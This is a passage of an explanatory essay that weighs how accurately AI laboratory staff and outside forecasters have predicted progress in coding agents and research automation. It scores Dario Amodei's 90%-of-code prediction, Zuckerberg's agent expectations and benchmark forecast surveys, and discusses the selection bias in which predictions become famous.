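METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. A lasting lack of research judgment might be such a bottleneck. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how METR considered this possibility.

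Anthropic staff's impressions of their own productivity had risen much faster than METR's estimate of the company's progress. The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice the gain staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

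### What a daily user would have noticed

The laboratories produced most of the encouraging results, while independent researchers produced the clearest failure. Bias may explain some of this difference, but the choice of tasks may too. Anthropic gave agents a score to improve in its most impressive trials, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately looked for questions that had no such score.

Someone who uses coding agents daily would have noticed some of these findings without reading about them, but probably missed others.

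| Finding | Who produced it | What a daily user could notice | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents beat people at improving fixed scores | Anthropic, with a Berkeley researcher on two of the trials | Agents make rapid progress once she gives them a score | Whether the gains hold up elsewhere, and how much luck contributed |
| Models often suggest a better step than a researcher's detour | Anthropic | An occasional suggestion that saves her time | Better steps she never asked for, and good decisions the agent would have got wrong |
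| Agents do the engineering but fail at open-ended research | Kirgis and colleagues, independently | Difficult engineering that works without her help | How the agent handles a failing project when nobody redirects it |
| Agents do well-defined research tasks, often with help | OpenAI, with an independent reading by Naam | How often she corrects her own agents | Success rates across the company, and whether they are rising |
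| AI speeds up Anthropic mainly as an assistant | METR, using Anthropic's data | That she gets more done | How much faster the company's models are improving |

OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main channels for technical help, and that a team that used to hold office hours for troubleshooting experiments has stopped. A researcher there could reasonably conclude that agents had replaced colleagues she used to rely on, though those colleagues mostly helped her with engineering.

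The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are much harder to see in ordinary work because they happened at points where a user would normally step in. A researcher who saw an agent abandon a promising idea after one small test would tell it to find better data, and a month later she might remember the project as the agent's work. To learn what the agent would have done without her, she would have to leave it alone for six days and then read the paper it wrote.

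## Past predictions: how forecasts from inside have turned out

If working with coding agents every day helps laboratory staff predict AI progress, their predictions should have come true more often than other people's. Nobody can score forecasts of full research automation yet, but the dates set for several predictions about coding and benchmarks have passed.

### Dario Amodei and 90% of the code

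Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known of these predictions on 10 March 2025. He said programming was not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He said more tentatively that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in March 2026. Programmers would still decide what to build and make the main design choices, but he expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too. He did not limit the prediction to Anthropic.

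The prediction failed by a wide margin when applied to all code. AI wrote about 30% of Microsoft's code in April 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*), so a company like Microsoft would have had to triple its share by September. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is only a rough guide, but the true share would have to be more than twice Claude's estimate for the prediction to be correct.

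Whether the prediction came true within Anthropic alone depends on which code is counted. In September Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, he said "on many teams", not uniformly. Ryan Greenblatt examined these claims in October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Drawing partly on private conversations with employees, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged, and concluded that it wrote 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting scripts that people run once would bring the share closer to 90%. He urged Anthropic to publish an official number with a clear definition.

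Greenblatt also scored the prediction, reading "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which implied roughly a 65% chance of success within six. He had expected it to fail, and thinks he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other forecaster gave it. Amodei's implied probability of failure was 35%, so Greenblatt's would have been a little over 70%. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Greenblatt by about two to one on similar questions, which is a small change.

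He expected the prediction to come true at Anthropic after 9 to 15 months instead, between December 2025 and June 2026. That looks about right. Nolan reports that a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90% in January, and Anthropic's stricter count of merged lines gave more than 80% in May. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in January that AI had written all of his own code for over two months. The company as a whole had not yet reached "essentially all", but the prediction was only that this "may" happen, which makes it almost impossible to prove wrong.

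Later assessments of Amodei's prediction depend on what the assessor considers important. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual scoring of public forecasts, calls it "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Fortune (2026) judged it largely true for Anthropic itself. Amodei himself said "That happened, at least at some places" in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview published by Patel. He also called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and said that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

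The two more favorable assessments of Amodei's prediction both get the dates wrong. Fortune misstates the window as six to nine months, and Amodei dated his prediction to eight or nine months before the interview, although at least ten had passed. Both errors make the prediction look more accurate than it was.

An Anthropic employee also told a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Greenblatt considers this plainly false, but the employee may have worked on one of the teams where it was true. Daily experience can therefore mislead people even about their own company's present, which should be much easier to judge than its future.

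### Mark Zuckerberg's expectations

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". In April he guessed that AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects within 12 to 18 months, and specified that he did not mean autocomplete. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* remarked that the goalposts had moved. The January prediction is hard to score because nobody agreed beforehand on what a mid-level engineer must be able to do. The April prediction ran until the end of October 2026, and scoring it would require Meta's records for those projects.

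On 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg told Meta staff that, for at least four months, progress on agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording heard by Reuters (Paul and Rozen, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*). He said Meta's executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code in January and February, when they began planning a restructuring. In May the company laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to teams focused on AI.

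This is one of the clearer cases of people forming expectations around a coding agent and then acting on them. The optimism came just after many programmers had started letting agents write most of their code. It is unclear how much the executives had used the agents themselves.

Zuckerberg said only that agents' improvement had not sped up as much as Meta expected, not that it had stopped. He gave no figures, so nobody can calculate how large the error was. He may have been describing Meta's difficulty in using agents as much as the agents' progress. He then predicted more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months, a period that ends in January 2027.

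### Forecasters outside the laboratories

Wider groups of forecasters have also made large errors, often by expecting too little progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

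The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have meant solving about two. A model with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem would still solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the forecast was for the best score by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. But the panel had made similar errors before. In a paper published in September 2025, the institute found that domain experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

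A group that expected much faster progress made better forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people about where AI would be at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| What they forecast | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
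| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
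| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecasters overestimated public concern about technology and progress on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to a coding agent's everyday work. They underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld, and especially revenue. One forecaster, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, was likewise somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Some of the accurate forecasts were easier to make than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so people who answered later had less progress left to predict.

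Epoch AI also compared participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group usually forecast higher benchmark scores. The second group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey therefore gives no sign that an early date for full automation reflects a better understanding of AI, which we would expect to lead to more accurate one-year forecasts.

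The published evidence doesn't show whether industry forecasters or academics predict better. Epoch AI doesn't compare the two groups, and the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its panel compares experts with superforecasters instead. METR's trial of experienced programmers pooled the forecasts of laboratory staff and academics.

Greenblatt was right to doubt Amodei, but some of his own forecasts now look too slow. In 2025 he extrapolated that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks in about 16 months, around the start of 2027. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours by May 2026. Greenblatt also expected that by the start of 2027 agents would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.1. METR's October 2026 assessment implies a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic. That estimate is uncertain and covers one company, but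 if it is even roughly right, Greenblatt underestimated the effect that matters most for research automation.

Insiders have had some successes as well. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. They did so on METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, but Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% was only about three hours. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the prediction without a success rate. OpenAI announced its research intern in the month it had promised, but it defined the intern and judged the result itself.

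### Mistaking automated engineering for automated research

Greenblatt's prediction about laboratory staff bears most directly on the value of their experience. He expected some of them to take heavily automated engineering as a sign that full research automation was months away, and to keep being wrong for more than a year. Under his assumptions, full automation would come one and a half to four years after engineering had been greatly accelerated.

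He imagined a period when engineers would be about three times as productive but still needed, and that period seems to have begun. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain. If the period began in December 2025, when many programmers handed most of their coding to agents, his assumptions imply full automation between mid-2027 and the end of 2029.

His prediction about people's reactions has not yet been properly tested. Most of the laboratories' public targets are further off than he described. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028, and in early 2026 Amodei expected AI to do all the coding in a software project within one or two years, which is less than automating research. In 2025 Anthropic did say it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research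 published Greenblatt's reasons for thinking this unlikely. But agents did not yet write most of Anthropic's code when it made that forecast, so heavily automated engineering cannot have caused it.

An anonymous survey of laboratory staff could test the first half of Greenblatt's prediction now. The results would support him if many staff gave full automation more than a 50% chance within 12 months and cited what agents do for them as the reason. They would count against him if most gave later dates even though agents wrote nearly all their code. Testing the second half, that the early forecasts are mistaken, would take another year, and Greenblatt would be wrong if full automation arrived in that time.

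### From one year of coding to ten years of research

If a laboratory researcher had correctly predicted every coding result of the past year, her forecast of full research automation would deserve only a little more trust, because people who disagree about full automation can agree about the next year's scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark progress means beyond the benchmarks. A year of rising scores is about as likely under either view, so predicting it correctly is little evidence about whose longer-term forecast is right.

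Correct predictions about several benchmarks should also count as fewer separate successes than they seem. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If so, someone who predicted that ability well in 2025 would have done well on most of the benchmarks.

Amodei is less certain about forecasts beyond coding. In the interview with Patel, he gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery. Choosing which research questions to pursue seems to be another such task, and a good record on code is weak evidence about it.

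Small errors in the assumed pace grow with the length of a forecast. Amodei's implied median for when AI would write 90% of the code was four and a half months away, and Greenblatt estimates that it took two to three times as long. In the same talk, Amodei said with 70% to 80% confidence that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners was two to four years away. If the midpoint of three years also became six to nine, such AI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. One prediction isn't enough to show that Amodei is always off by this factor, and Greenblatt's extrapolation of time horizons was wrong by about as much in the other direction.

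### Why famous predictions are a biased sample

*2025 in AI predictions* scores 12 forecasts about 2025. AI fell short of nine and exceeded one. Another came partly true, and one, by the sceptic Gary Marcus, was correct. According to the review, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results, so these forecasts may not be representative of how often people in AI exaggerate.

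Suppose 1,000 laboratory employees privately forecast when agents will reach some milestone, and half of their dates turn out to be too early and half too late. If journalists report only the ten earliest dates, all ten will almost certainly be too early. A reader who knows only those ten will think the laboratory is far too optimistic, even though its typical employee is not.

The timing of the scoring adds to the bias. At the end of 2026, we can score only forecasts with dates up to 2026. Someone who expected research automation in 2027 could soon be proven wrong, while an academic who expects it in 2060 will not be proven wrong for decades unless it arrives early. Comparing the well-known failures of laboratory leaders with the apparently clean records of sceptics therefore favours the sceptics.

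Greenblatt praised Amodei for making a specific prediction and worried that criticising him would discourage executives from making them. He would like laboratories to predict, for the next 3 to 12 months, which software tasks agents will complete on their own and how much agents will speed up engineers. If laboratory staff and academics privately gave probabilities for the same questions, and an outside group scored everyone's answers, the comparison between the two groups would not depend on whose predictions became famous. Recording how much each person uses agents would also show whether heavy users forecast better than colleagues at the same institution who use them less.
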